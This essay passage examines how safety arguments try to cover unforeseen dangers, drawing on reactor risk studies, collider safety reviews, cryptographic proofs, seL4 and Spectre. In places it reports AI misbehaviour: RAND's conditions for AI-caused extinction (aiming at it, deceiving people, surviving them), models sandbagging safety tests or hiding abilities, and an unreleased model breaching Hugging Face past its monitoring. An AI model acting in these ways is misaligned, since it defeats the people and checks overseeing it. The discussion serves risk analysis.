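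Three Mile Island followed ten weeks later. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the total was 500, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2.5 percent at the team's estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 12 percent at the pessimistic end of its range, one per 4,000. The accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but one accident isn't enough to tell by how much.

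The list itself did better. The accident combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error, and WASH-1400 had named all three as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that regulators' priorities did not adequately reflect this. The people responsible for reactor safety had therefore already been warned about these risks, and a more complete list would not have helped them much.

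### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Reactor analysts can compare their list with operating experience, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, had to rely on scenarios alone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which one convincing scenario would have refuted. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all.

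The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. It judged that a nuclear war, including any resulting cold and famine, would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Releasing several diseases together might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming also seemed insufficient to kill everyone, although very large quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases might make the planet uninhabitable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that pandemics were the biggest threat of the three.

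RAND's researchers then identified four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction: aim at it, control the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep running after people were gone. If every scenario needs all four, blocking any one of them would prevent extinction, and developers would know what to watch for. But the researchers derived these requirements from only three scenarios, so they haven't shown that other scenarios would need them too. Other researchers worry about an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and it isn't obvious that such an AI would be aiming at extinction.

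The study could neither confirm its hypothesis nor rule out extinction. Even if all three scenarios had clearly failed, that would have been little evidence about weapons nobody has invented yet. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario could be quite likely to succeed without being certain to. The question was only about extinction, so it did not cover a disaster that killed most people or left an AI permanently in charge of the survivors.

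### How AI developers choose which risks to track

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers have to decide which risks to include, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the chosen risks have a credible pathway to extreme harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that most cover two to four areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, usually without explaining why they exclude others.

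OpenAI has an unusually explicit rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies for the closest tracking only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | Dangers nobody can yet explain |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Abilities that tests can't yet detect |
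| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller harms, even if there are many |
| Net new | The harm was not already possible at that scale or cost, or for that attacker, with tools such as those of 2021 | Dangers that existing tools already create |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible remedy | Slow harms that people could still reverse |

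OpenAI took these criteria partly from Meta, and Stelling and colleagues credit both companies with them. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still assessed its new model under the framework and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. So the causal-pathway rule was apparently still in force then, although the rewrite may change it.

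The rule is practical because developers can't design a test for a danger that no one can describe, and without it they might have to give any vague worry the same attention as a worked-out threat. But the rule excludes by definition many of the dangers missing from the list, so passing every test under the framework clears a model only of the dangers people could explain beforehand. Cohere, another developer, rejects risks from autonomous AI partly because research on them often lacks clear threat models. That is a reason to call these risks uncertain, but it doesn't show that they are small.

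OpenAI also has a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These include acting alone over long periods, replicating without human help, and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. This tier makes the list longer, but only by adding capabilities that have already been named. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns". Stelling and colleagues scored the later frameworks of twelve developers on whether they commit to looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk, and none scored above 10 percent. The scores cover only what the frameworks commit to, so some developers may do more in private.

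These lists also change. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control over AI, which researchers had been writing about for many years.

### Learning from accidents

Airlines became safe without anyone first completing a list of possible failures. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The metal cracked from fatigue much sooner than the designers had expected, and engineers applied the lesson to later aircraft. On this view, people should make a reasonable effort to foresee failures, then watch closely and fix what goes wrong.

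This works if failures are survivable and informative. A crash may kill everyone on board, but investigators, the industry and the rest of society survive to learn from it. Investigators also need wreckage, recordings or witnesses to work out what happened.

Discovering a missed scenario helps only if someone acts on it. In 1972, a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Ontario, and the cabin floor partly collapsed and damaged the flight controls. The crew landed and everyone survived. The designers had missed this connection between the cargo compartment and the controls, but even after the warning, the manufacturer and the regulator settled for limited changes. Two years later, the same kind of failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

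AI developers can learn in this way too. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As at Three Mile Island, something close to the failure was already on the list, because OpenAI's 2025 framework had warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past the restrictions and monitoring meant to contain it. Society survived the breach, and OpenAI announced stricter safeguards, though it said the breach was not the only reason for them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

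Karnofsky similarly recommends that companies adopt rough safety rules early and improve them as they learn, because mature risk management could take decades. But he also notes that there may be no solid evidence about some dangers until AI systems clearly pose them, and by then the risk may be significant.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why learning from accidents may work less well for AI than it did for older industries. Some harms could be global or irreversible, so there would be no second attempt. A model might conceal a dangerous ability, so its developers would learn nothing from a test that should have revealed a problem. Capabilities can also improve faster than safeguards, and lessons from one model may not apply to its successor.

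Learning from failures can therefore replace a complete list only where people have good reason to expect society to survive the next failure. For an airliner, that reason is the limited number of people on board and on the ground below. For an advanced AI system, people would need to show that no failure, including one nobody has imagined, could do irreversible harm before anyone had learned from it, which is itself a claim about every possible scenario.

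## How can nature's record rule out dangers nobody has thought of?

One good reason to expect society to survive an experiment is that nature has already performed it many times and the world is still here. Physicists have developed this argument furthest for particle colliders, machines that accelerate particles and smash them together.

When a collider reaches a new energy, it may create things that no laboratory has made before. People have worried about three possibilities. A collision might make a microscopic black hole that gradually swallows the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Theory gives reasons to dismiss all three, but collisions at a new energy might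 also be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of.

### A hundred thousand colliders

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly bare atomic nuclei, and they have been hitting the Earth since it formed. The argument from them has four steps:

1. Cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, in far greater numbers.
2. If such collisions had any appreciable chance of destroying a planet or a star, many planets and stars would have gone.
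3. They are still there.
4. So no mechanism that such collisions set off, known or unknown, has an appreciable chance of destroying a planet or a star.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, put numbers to this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The design called for protons to meet head-on with 7 TeV each (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), which makes 14 TeV available for creating new particles. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If a proton with energy E strikes a proton at rest, the energy available is roughly

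√(2 × E × mc²)

where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electronvolts. To match the LHC, E has to be about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. The most energetic cosmic rays on record have about a thousand times that.

About 250,000 cosmic rays above this threshold hit the Earth every second. The LHC was to produce a billion collisions a second in each of its two largest detectors, which is 4,000 times as many, but cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years. They have caused more than 3 × 10²² collisions here, against about 10¹⁷ in each detector over the planned life of the experiments. The collisions on Earth are therefore equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has had the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and Ellis and colleagues estimate 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible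 universe.

These counts put an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is above zero. If each programme had a 3 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Earth would still have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving 100,000 of them. So at 95 percent confidence, Earth's survival shows only that the risk is below 3 in 100,000, which is little reassurance when the harm is the end of the world. The Sun's survival lowers the limit to 3 in a billion. The 10³¹ programmes on other stars could lower it enormously, but only to the extent that astronomers would notice stars disappearing.

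### Fast particles and slow ones

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of collision can produce particles moving at very different speeds. Two protons that meet head-on in a collider have equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy new particle may come out almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, everything it creates keeps moving forward. A black hole with a mass of 14 TeV would travel at more than 99.999999 percent of the speed of light. It might pass right through the Earth, whereas a slow one from a collider could stay and grow.

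The debris's speed doesn't matter for a change in the state of empty space, which would spread regardless. It also makes little difference for charged particles, because matter slows them down. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated that the Earth would stop black holes with one unit of electric charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop much heavier ones. But a neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would scatter about once on its way through the Earth, and the Sun couldn't reliably stop it either.

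A neutral black hole from the LHC would be dangerous only if several unlikely things were true. Space would need extra dimensions that make gravity strong at the LHC's energies. Black holes would also have to be stable, although theory predicts that such small ones evaporate almost at once. And whatever prevented the evaporation would still have to let them lose their charge. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on evaporation. Physicists widely expect black holes to evaporate, but by 2008 no experiment had directly detected the radiation involved. Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that the theory was wrong and looked for observations that could show whether stable black holes would be dangerous.

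### Eight white dwarfs

The argument requires natural objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a body about the size of the Earth. A neutron star is denser still. If cosmic rays can make stable black holes, these stars should have trapped many of them and been consumed from the inside.

Giddings and Mangano made opposite assumptions for the Earth and for the stars, so that any error would favour the danger. On Earth, they assumed that a trapped black hole grows as fast as physics allows, and in a dense star, as slowly as it allows. The results depend on how many dimensions space and time have in total:

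| Dimensions | Shortest time for serious growth in the Earth | Longest time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Tens or hundreds of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to more than 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would die before the black hole did any harm. With five or six, the black hole could harm the Earth much sooner, but then white dwarfs wouldn't last, and astronomers know of some that are more than a billion years old.

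A white dwarf can serve as evidence only if it is heavy enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray and has a weak magnetic field. A strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano give eight examples, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Neutron stars have much stronger fields, so Giddings and Mangano relied partly on neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays hit the companion star and make neutral black holes, which the magnetic field can't deflect, and some of these black holes fly on into the neutron star.

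The argument still assumes that estimates of those white dwarfs' masses, ages and magnetic fields are about right, though astronomers disagreed about the mass of one of the eight. It also assumes that gravity works in the usual way at distances much larger than the black hole, and that radiation from infalling matter doesn't slow the black hole's growth in a star while leaving its growth in the Earth unaffected. The white-dwarf argument holds even if all the cosmic rays are iron nuclei, the worst case that Giddings and Mangano considered. The neutron-star argument is weaker because it needs either lighter nuclei or a flux of very energetic neutrinos that nobody had yet measured.

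Closing the gap also narrowed the argument, which originally covered anything a collision might produce but now follows a particular object through a particular star. Giddings and Mangano think their limits probably extend to other dangerous objects that interact with matter about as strongly, but that leaves out unknown objects that interact differently. *The Black Hole Case* criticizes the 2008 safety review for going well beyond Giddings and Mangano's conclusions. This seems fair where the review dismisses "any conceivable threat", although Giddings and Mangano were not cautious either when they wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

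### Gold nuclei and the Moon

Physicists had faced the same gap nine years earlier, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. RHIC was to collide gold nuclei, and the main worry was strangelets. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an ordinary atom. A stable one with a negative charge would attract nuclei and might absorb them one after another until it consumed the planet.

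The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its rocky surface directly. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), estimated how many of these collisions it had survived in five billion years. Iron nuclei had hit iron nuclei about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, but only about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energy. Nuclei about as heavy as gold had hit iron at RHIC's energy about 2 × 10¹⁷ times. The Moon gives no useful limit for collisions between gold nuclei, and RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ of those in ten years.

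The more closely a natural collision has to resemble the planned one, the fewer examples there are. We can't tell by counting collisions whether iron is close enough to gold, because that is a question about physics. Jaffe and colleagues thought it was reasonable to assume that the laws of physics don't suddenly change between slightly different conditions. They also said that no limit is possible if people may make arbitrarily bad assumptions in search of a worst case.

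Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered a very bad case in which strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy or above, and always move slowly relative to the centre of the collision. A strangelet made on the Moon would then hit the rock at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, since strangelets are likely to be about as fragile as nuclei. The Moon's survival would therefore not be evidence that the slow strangelets RHIC might make are safe.

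Dar and colleagues therefore looked for a natural collider and found one in space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star. The strangelet would then consume the star, releasing energy on the scale of a supernova.

Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that an average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy with 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year, averaged over ten billion years. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and Dar and colleagues judged that strangelets couldn't account for more than half that number without anyone noticing. This makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the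 risk from RHIC was below one in 500 million per year, so they concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

The limit would not apply to strangelets that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before they could become part of a star. Cosmic rays could make these without leaving a trace, while one made at RHIC would have time to start consuming its surroundings. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this, and Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined ways to evade the limits. But this gap doesn't make the danger any more likely. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which suggested that making a dangerous strangelet would require several improbable things at once. In one model, the chance that RHIC would make a typical negative strangelet over its lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That is far lower than any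 limit that could be drawn from the stars, but it depends on the model being right.

RHIC's own results later supported the comparison with the Moon. Ellis and colleagues report that its collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, followed the same pattern as those between gold nuclei. This evidence was useful for the LHC but came too late for the decision to switch RHIC on.

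### How small is small enough?

The highest risk that the evidence allows is one in 500 million per year. "Safe for 500 million years" is a strange way to describe this result, because at that level of risk, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how the physicist Adrian Kent exposed the problem by showing that, by the same reasoning, a limit 100 million times weaker would have made RHIC "safe" for five years, even though it would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

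*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2004) argued that such limits should be judged by expected harm, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. About six billion people were alive when RHIC started, so ten years at the highest risk allowed by Dar and colleagues' limit would mean 120 expected deaths. Few people would call an experiment safe if it was expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation exposure, the risk of a global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Dar and colleagues' limit, which is based on supernovae, is two million times higher.

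Kent questioned how much the limit could prove. He didn't claim that RHIC was likely to destroy anything. The true risk may be far below the limit, or zero, but anyone who relies on nature's record alone, without trusting theory about strangelets, can show only that the risk is no higher than the limit. Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent wanted people to agree on that level before an experiment was planned, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN.

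### Only survivors can check the record

Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to study it if Earth had been destroyed before humans appeared. Suppose that some natural disaster destroys 999 of every 1,000 planets like ours before intelligent life appears. Everyone who later studies their planet's history will live on a survivor and find billions of years without such a disaster, just as they would if the disaster never happened anywhere. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes a similar point about the record of catastrophes in the evolution of life on Earth.

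The problem is worst for a change in the state of empty space. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had occurred in the region from which such a change could already have reached us. With updated data, Jaffe and colleagues counted about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, and put the chance that RHIC would trigger the change below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The limit for gold, for which they had fewer data, was 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Both figures are far smaller than the chance that the calculation contains a mistake. Both also rely on our existence as evidence, because the change would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, and no one could have seen it happen elsewhere.

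Evidence from distant stars largely avoids this problem, because people on Earth would survive the destruction of a white dwarf and could notice that such stars were missing. The eight white dwarfs are survivors too, but we should not expect to find any that survived by luck. In the most conservative case that Giddings and Mangano calculated, such a star would catch more than 100 black holes in 50 million years. If the black holes arrive at random, the chance that the star catches none is less than e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

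Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the date when the Earth formed to look for a limit on how often disasters happen that would hold even though only survivors can calculate it. If disasters struck any given place at random, on average once every billion years, a place would have only about a 2 percent chance of lasting an extra four billion years, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed fairly late compared with other planets that could support life. They therefore concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such natural disasters happen less than once per billion years.

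*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this argument works only if the disaster is as effective at preventing planets from forming as at destroying existing ones. If it strikes only finished planets, an early planet and a late one face the same odds of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence that the disaster is rare. The objection is strong for hostile robots that colonize planets, one of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. It is weaker for a change in empty space, which could destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerator experiments, which they called reassuringly small, is a thousand times higher than the risk Kent thought radiation policy would permit.

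### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had a similar worry but no comparable record. They wondered whether a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, later said that he never believed it, and he found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's early calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report is dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test, but earlier calculations had already reassured the scientists.

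Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued from an energy balance. A fire spreads only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that, whatever the temperature of the air, the losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". This is a structural impossibility argument because every scenario in which the atmosphere burns would need the gains to exceed the losses, whatever kind of bomb started the fire.

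They called the ratio of energy losses to gains a safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, which they found disquieting. But they had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and the bombs then under consideration couldn't heat the air that much. A far larger bomb might, but they expected another form of energy loss to dominate in so much hot air.

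Physicists could improve the energy-balance argument by measuring how nitrogen nuclei react, and they could see how large an error would overturn its conclusion. The cosmic-ray argument gives no such margin, because it doesn't explain why the collisions are harmless. But it still works if physicists have misunderstood the reactions, whereas a large enough mistake about nitrogen would have invalidated the energy-balance argument. Outsiders couldn't look for such a mistake until the report was declassified in 1973.

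Nature's record can rule out unknown dangers only if a natural equivalent of the planned experiment has already occurred. The natural events have to match the experiment in every respect that affects the outcome, which may include easily overlooked details such as the speed of the debris. They also have to have happened often enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, in places where a disaster would leave traces and observers to find them. Cosmic rays come close to meeting these conditions for colliders. Advanced AI systems have no comparable natural record, so a general argument for their safety has to start from what people know about the systems themselves.

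## How can a proof cover every case at once?

Known facts about a system are sometimes enough to settle a question about every possible case. A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows how. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares left, and a domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board?

Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and proving this doesn't require trying any arrangements. A few thousand failed attempts would prove little anyway, since a complete board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways. The proof instead counts colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each.

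The same reasoning applies to a half-covered board. At the start, the uncovered squares of one colour outnumber the others by two. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the difference is still two after every move. On a finished board it would be zero, so no series of moves can finish it.

Counting colours can rule a covering out, but it can't show that one exists. Suppose someone takes a complete chessboard and removes the two squares next to one corner, which have the same colour, and two squares of the other colour from the middle. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but the corner square has no neighbour left, so no domino can cover it. Similarly, if an argument fails to rule out a catastrophe, that doesn't show that the catastrophe can happen.

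### Fifty valves

The difference of two is an invariant because it holds at the start and every move preserves it. Engineers can use an invariant to show that a machine never reaches a catastrophic state, if the invariant is false in every such state.

Imagine a chemical plant with 50 valves, each either open or closed. The valves have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 36 years. Two of the chemicals explode if they mix, which happens when valves A and B are open together, as they are in a quarter of the combinations. An interlock, a device that blocks dangerous commands, refuses to open A unless B is closed, and refuses to open B unless A is closed. The invariant is that at least one of A and B is closed, and it needs three checks:

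1. Operators start the plant with every valve closed, so the invariant holds at the start.
2. The interlock opens A only while B is closed, and B is still closed afterwards. The same is true with A and B swapped. Closing a valve can't break the invariant, and moving any of the other 48 valves leaves A and B as they were.
3. The explosion needs A and B open together, which contradicts the invariant.

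If some sequence of commands ended with both valves open, there would be a first command that broke the invariant, and the second check shows that no command can. The proof therefore covers command sequences of any length, whether they come from a tired operator, a software fault or a saboteur, as long as every command goes through the interlock.

The proof assumes that the interlock handles one command at a time, with checking and opening as a single step. In this plant they are separate steps. Suppose both valves are closed and two operators ask to open valves A and B at the same instant. The interlock checks that B is closed and approves the first request, then checks that A is closed and approves the second, and both valves open.

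The proof also assumes that the interlock has the correct position of each valve. If it relies on a record in its memory, the invariant is too weak, because the record might list B as closed when B is open. If A is closed, the invariant still holds, but the next command could open A. Engineers would have to add a second statement, that the record matches the valves, and show that every step preserves both. Finding these extra statements is often the hard part of a real proof. This proof also depends on the hardware, because a valve can jam open after a command to close it, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island.

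The proof for an interlock covers every route to the bad state that somebody defined, including routes nobody has imagined, but it doesn't cover other bad states. Even a perfect interlock on valves A and B doesn't protect a tank that valve C can overfill.

### Using the attacker to solve a hard problem

The valve proof works because the plant has only a few kinds of step. Someone trying to break a code can do any calculation, so cryptographers can't check each kind of step. They often use a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to a mathematical problem that people believe is too hard to solve.

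An encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979 gives a simple example. The owner picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. The owner can use the two primes to recover the message. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the primes has also found some way to recover it.

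We can use this attacker to find the primes. For example, if n = 77, we secretly pick 10, square it, divide by 77 and give the attacker the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The attacker gives us one of them but can't tell which one we started from. If it is 32, we subtract our 10 to get 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the primes. If it is 45, the same calculation gives 7, the other prime. The answers 10 and 67 don't help, so we try again with a new secret number. Each attempt works half the time, so the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about one in a million.

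So anyone who can reliably break the encryption can also find the prime factors of n. This holds no matter how the attacker breaks it. If factoring large numbers is infeasible, so is every attack of this kind, including those no one has thought of.

But the proof covers only an attacker who gets no help from the owner. Suppose the attacker can persuade the owner to decrypt a number and reveal the result. He can then pick a secret number, send its encrypted form to the owner, and use the answer to find the primes with the same calculation we used in the proof, which breaks the method.

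### How much do security proofs prove?

The cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that proofs by reduction rule out essentially all shortcuts, even ones "we have not yet even imagined". Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, reply that he has repeatedly been proved wrong. They collected many cases in which attackers broke a system with a security proof, or in which the proof turned out to guarantee very little.

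In one Bluetooth mode, two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number calculated partly from the points, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this mode was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found that an intruder could change both y coordinates to zero in transit. The displayed numbers still matched, because the calculation used only the points' x coordinates. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the intruder also knew. Lindell's proof had used the whole of each point to calculate the number, so his version of the protocol would have detected the change.

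A proof can also leave out something an attacker can observe. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that one way of combining encryption with a check for tampering, which the TLS protocol used to protect internet traffic, was secure. His model omitted the padding, the extra characters that bring a message to a standard length. Two years later, other researchers showed that an attacker could send altered messages and work out some of the original text from how they were rejected, for example by timing the response. A new version of TLS removed most of the timing difference, and people judged the rest too small to exploit. In 2011, researchers proved that version secure on the assumption that a rejection doesn't reveal its cause. In 2013, an attack exploited the remaining timing difference.

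A third difficulty is that a reduction may be correct but slow. Suppose solving the hard problem with the attacker's help takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack itself. If the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis that found a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴, for reasonable settings, in one proof behind lattice-based encryption, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. A proof with a factor that large provides no practical guarantee, although the encryption may still be secure.

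Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to keep writing proofs. They think proofs make designers more precise and let testers concentrate on the attacks a proof doesn't cover. But they would rather call proofs "arguments", because the word "proof" suggests complete certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, had already replied to an earlier paper of theirs in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He points out that attackers act after the designers have finished, usually in ways the designers didn't foresee. He therefore thinks the only assumptions designers can justify about attackers concern their computing power.

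Goldreich thinks people blame proofs for failures that bad definitions caused. For instance, a designer might define encryption as secure if no attacker can find the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would satisfy that definition. If the designer instead requires that no attacker can recover the whole message, a scheme that encrypts only the second half might pass. Goldreich prefers to compare the real system with an imaginary channel that is perfectly private. Roughly, the system is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't learn from the perfect channel. This definition covers leaks of the first half, the last word or anything else about the message, so nobody has to list them.

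Goldreich's distinction fits the Bluetooth and TLS cases, where the reasoning was sound but described a different system from the one people used. It doesn't fit other cases that Koblitz and Menezes list, where the proof itself contained an ordinary mistake, which in one case went unnoticed for thirteen years. Goldreich answers that mistakes are a reason to do proofs more carefully. That seems right as advice to researchers, but someone whose phone is hacked is no better off if the error was in the definition rather than the proof. For a safety argument, the main benefit of a proof is that people can study one definition and a few assumptions instead of an endless list of attacks. Attackers can study them too, and can use the proof to avoid spending time on attacks it rules out.

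### A kernel with a proof

In principle, researchers can reduce the mismatch between a proof and the finished software by proving properties of the code that runs. The most ambitious early success was seL4, a kernel built in Sydney. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the computer, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. Like the proof for the valves, it uses an invariant, which is that the state of the running code matches a state in the specification. The proof shows that whatever the code does next corresponds to something the specification permits. People wrote the proof and a computer checked it. A program with a googol of bad inputs, like the one in the MIRI dialogue,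 could not be proved correct this way, however rare those inputs were.

A specification can itself permit something harmful, so the team also proved that a program running on seL4 can change only what its permissions allow. They proved that the kernel, when set up to do so, keeps information from passing between separate parts of a system. Later, they compared the C code with the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the software that translates one into the other.

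The seL4 proof took a lot of work. *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, dates the original proof to 2009. The group says the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Designing, documenting, programming and verifying the 2009 version took about 25 person-years, including research on new methods and tools. That is 300 verified lines per person-year. At the same rate, a program of ten million lines would take about 33,000 person-years. This estimate is crude, because better tools reduce the work while the interactions in a larger program add to it.

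Klein and colleagues state that they still assume the correctness of the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), and some code written by hand in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a group of attacks that work on most modern processors. These processors save time by guessing. When a program has to check whether a position lies inside a table, the processor may guess that it does and carry on before it knows the answer. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. One version of Spectre exploits this in four steps:

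1. The attacker repeatedly supplies valid positions, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
2. He then supplies a position outside the table, where a secret byte is stored.
3. The processor guesses wrongly, reads the secret byte and uses it to choose one of 256 places in memory, which it loads into the cache. It then notices the mistake and discards the results, but the cache doesn't change back.
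4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one is in the cache, which reveals the secret byte.

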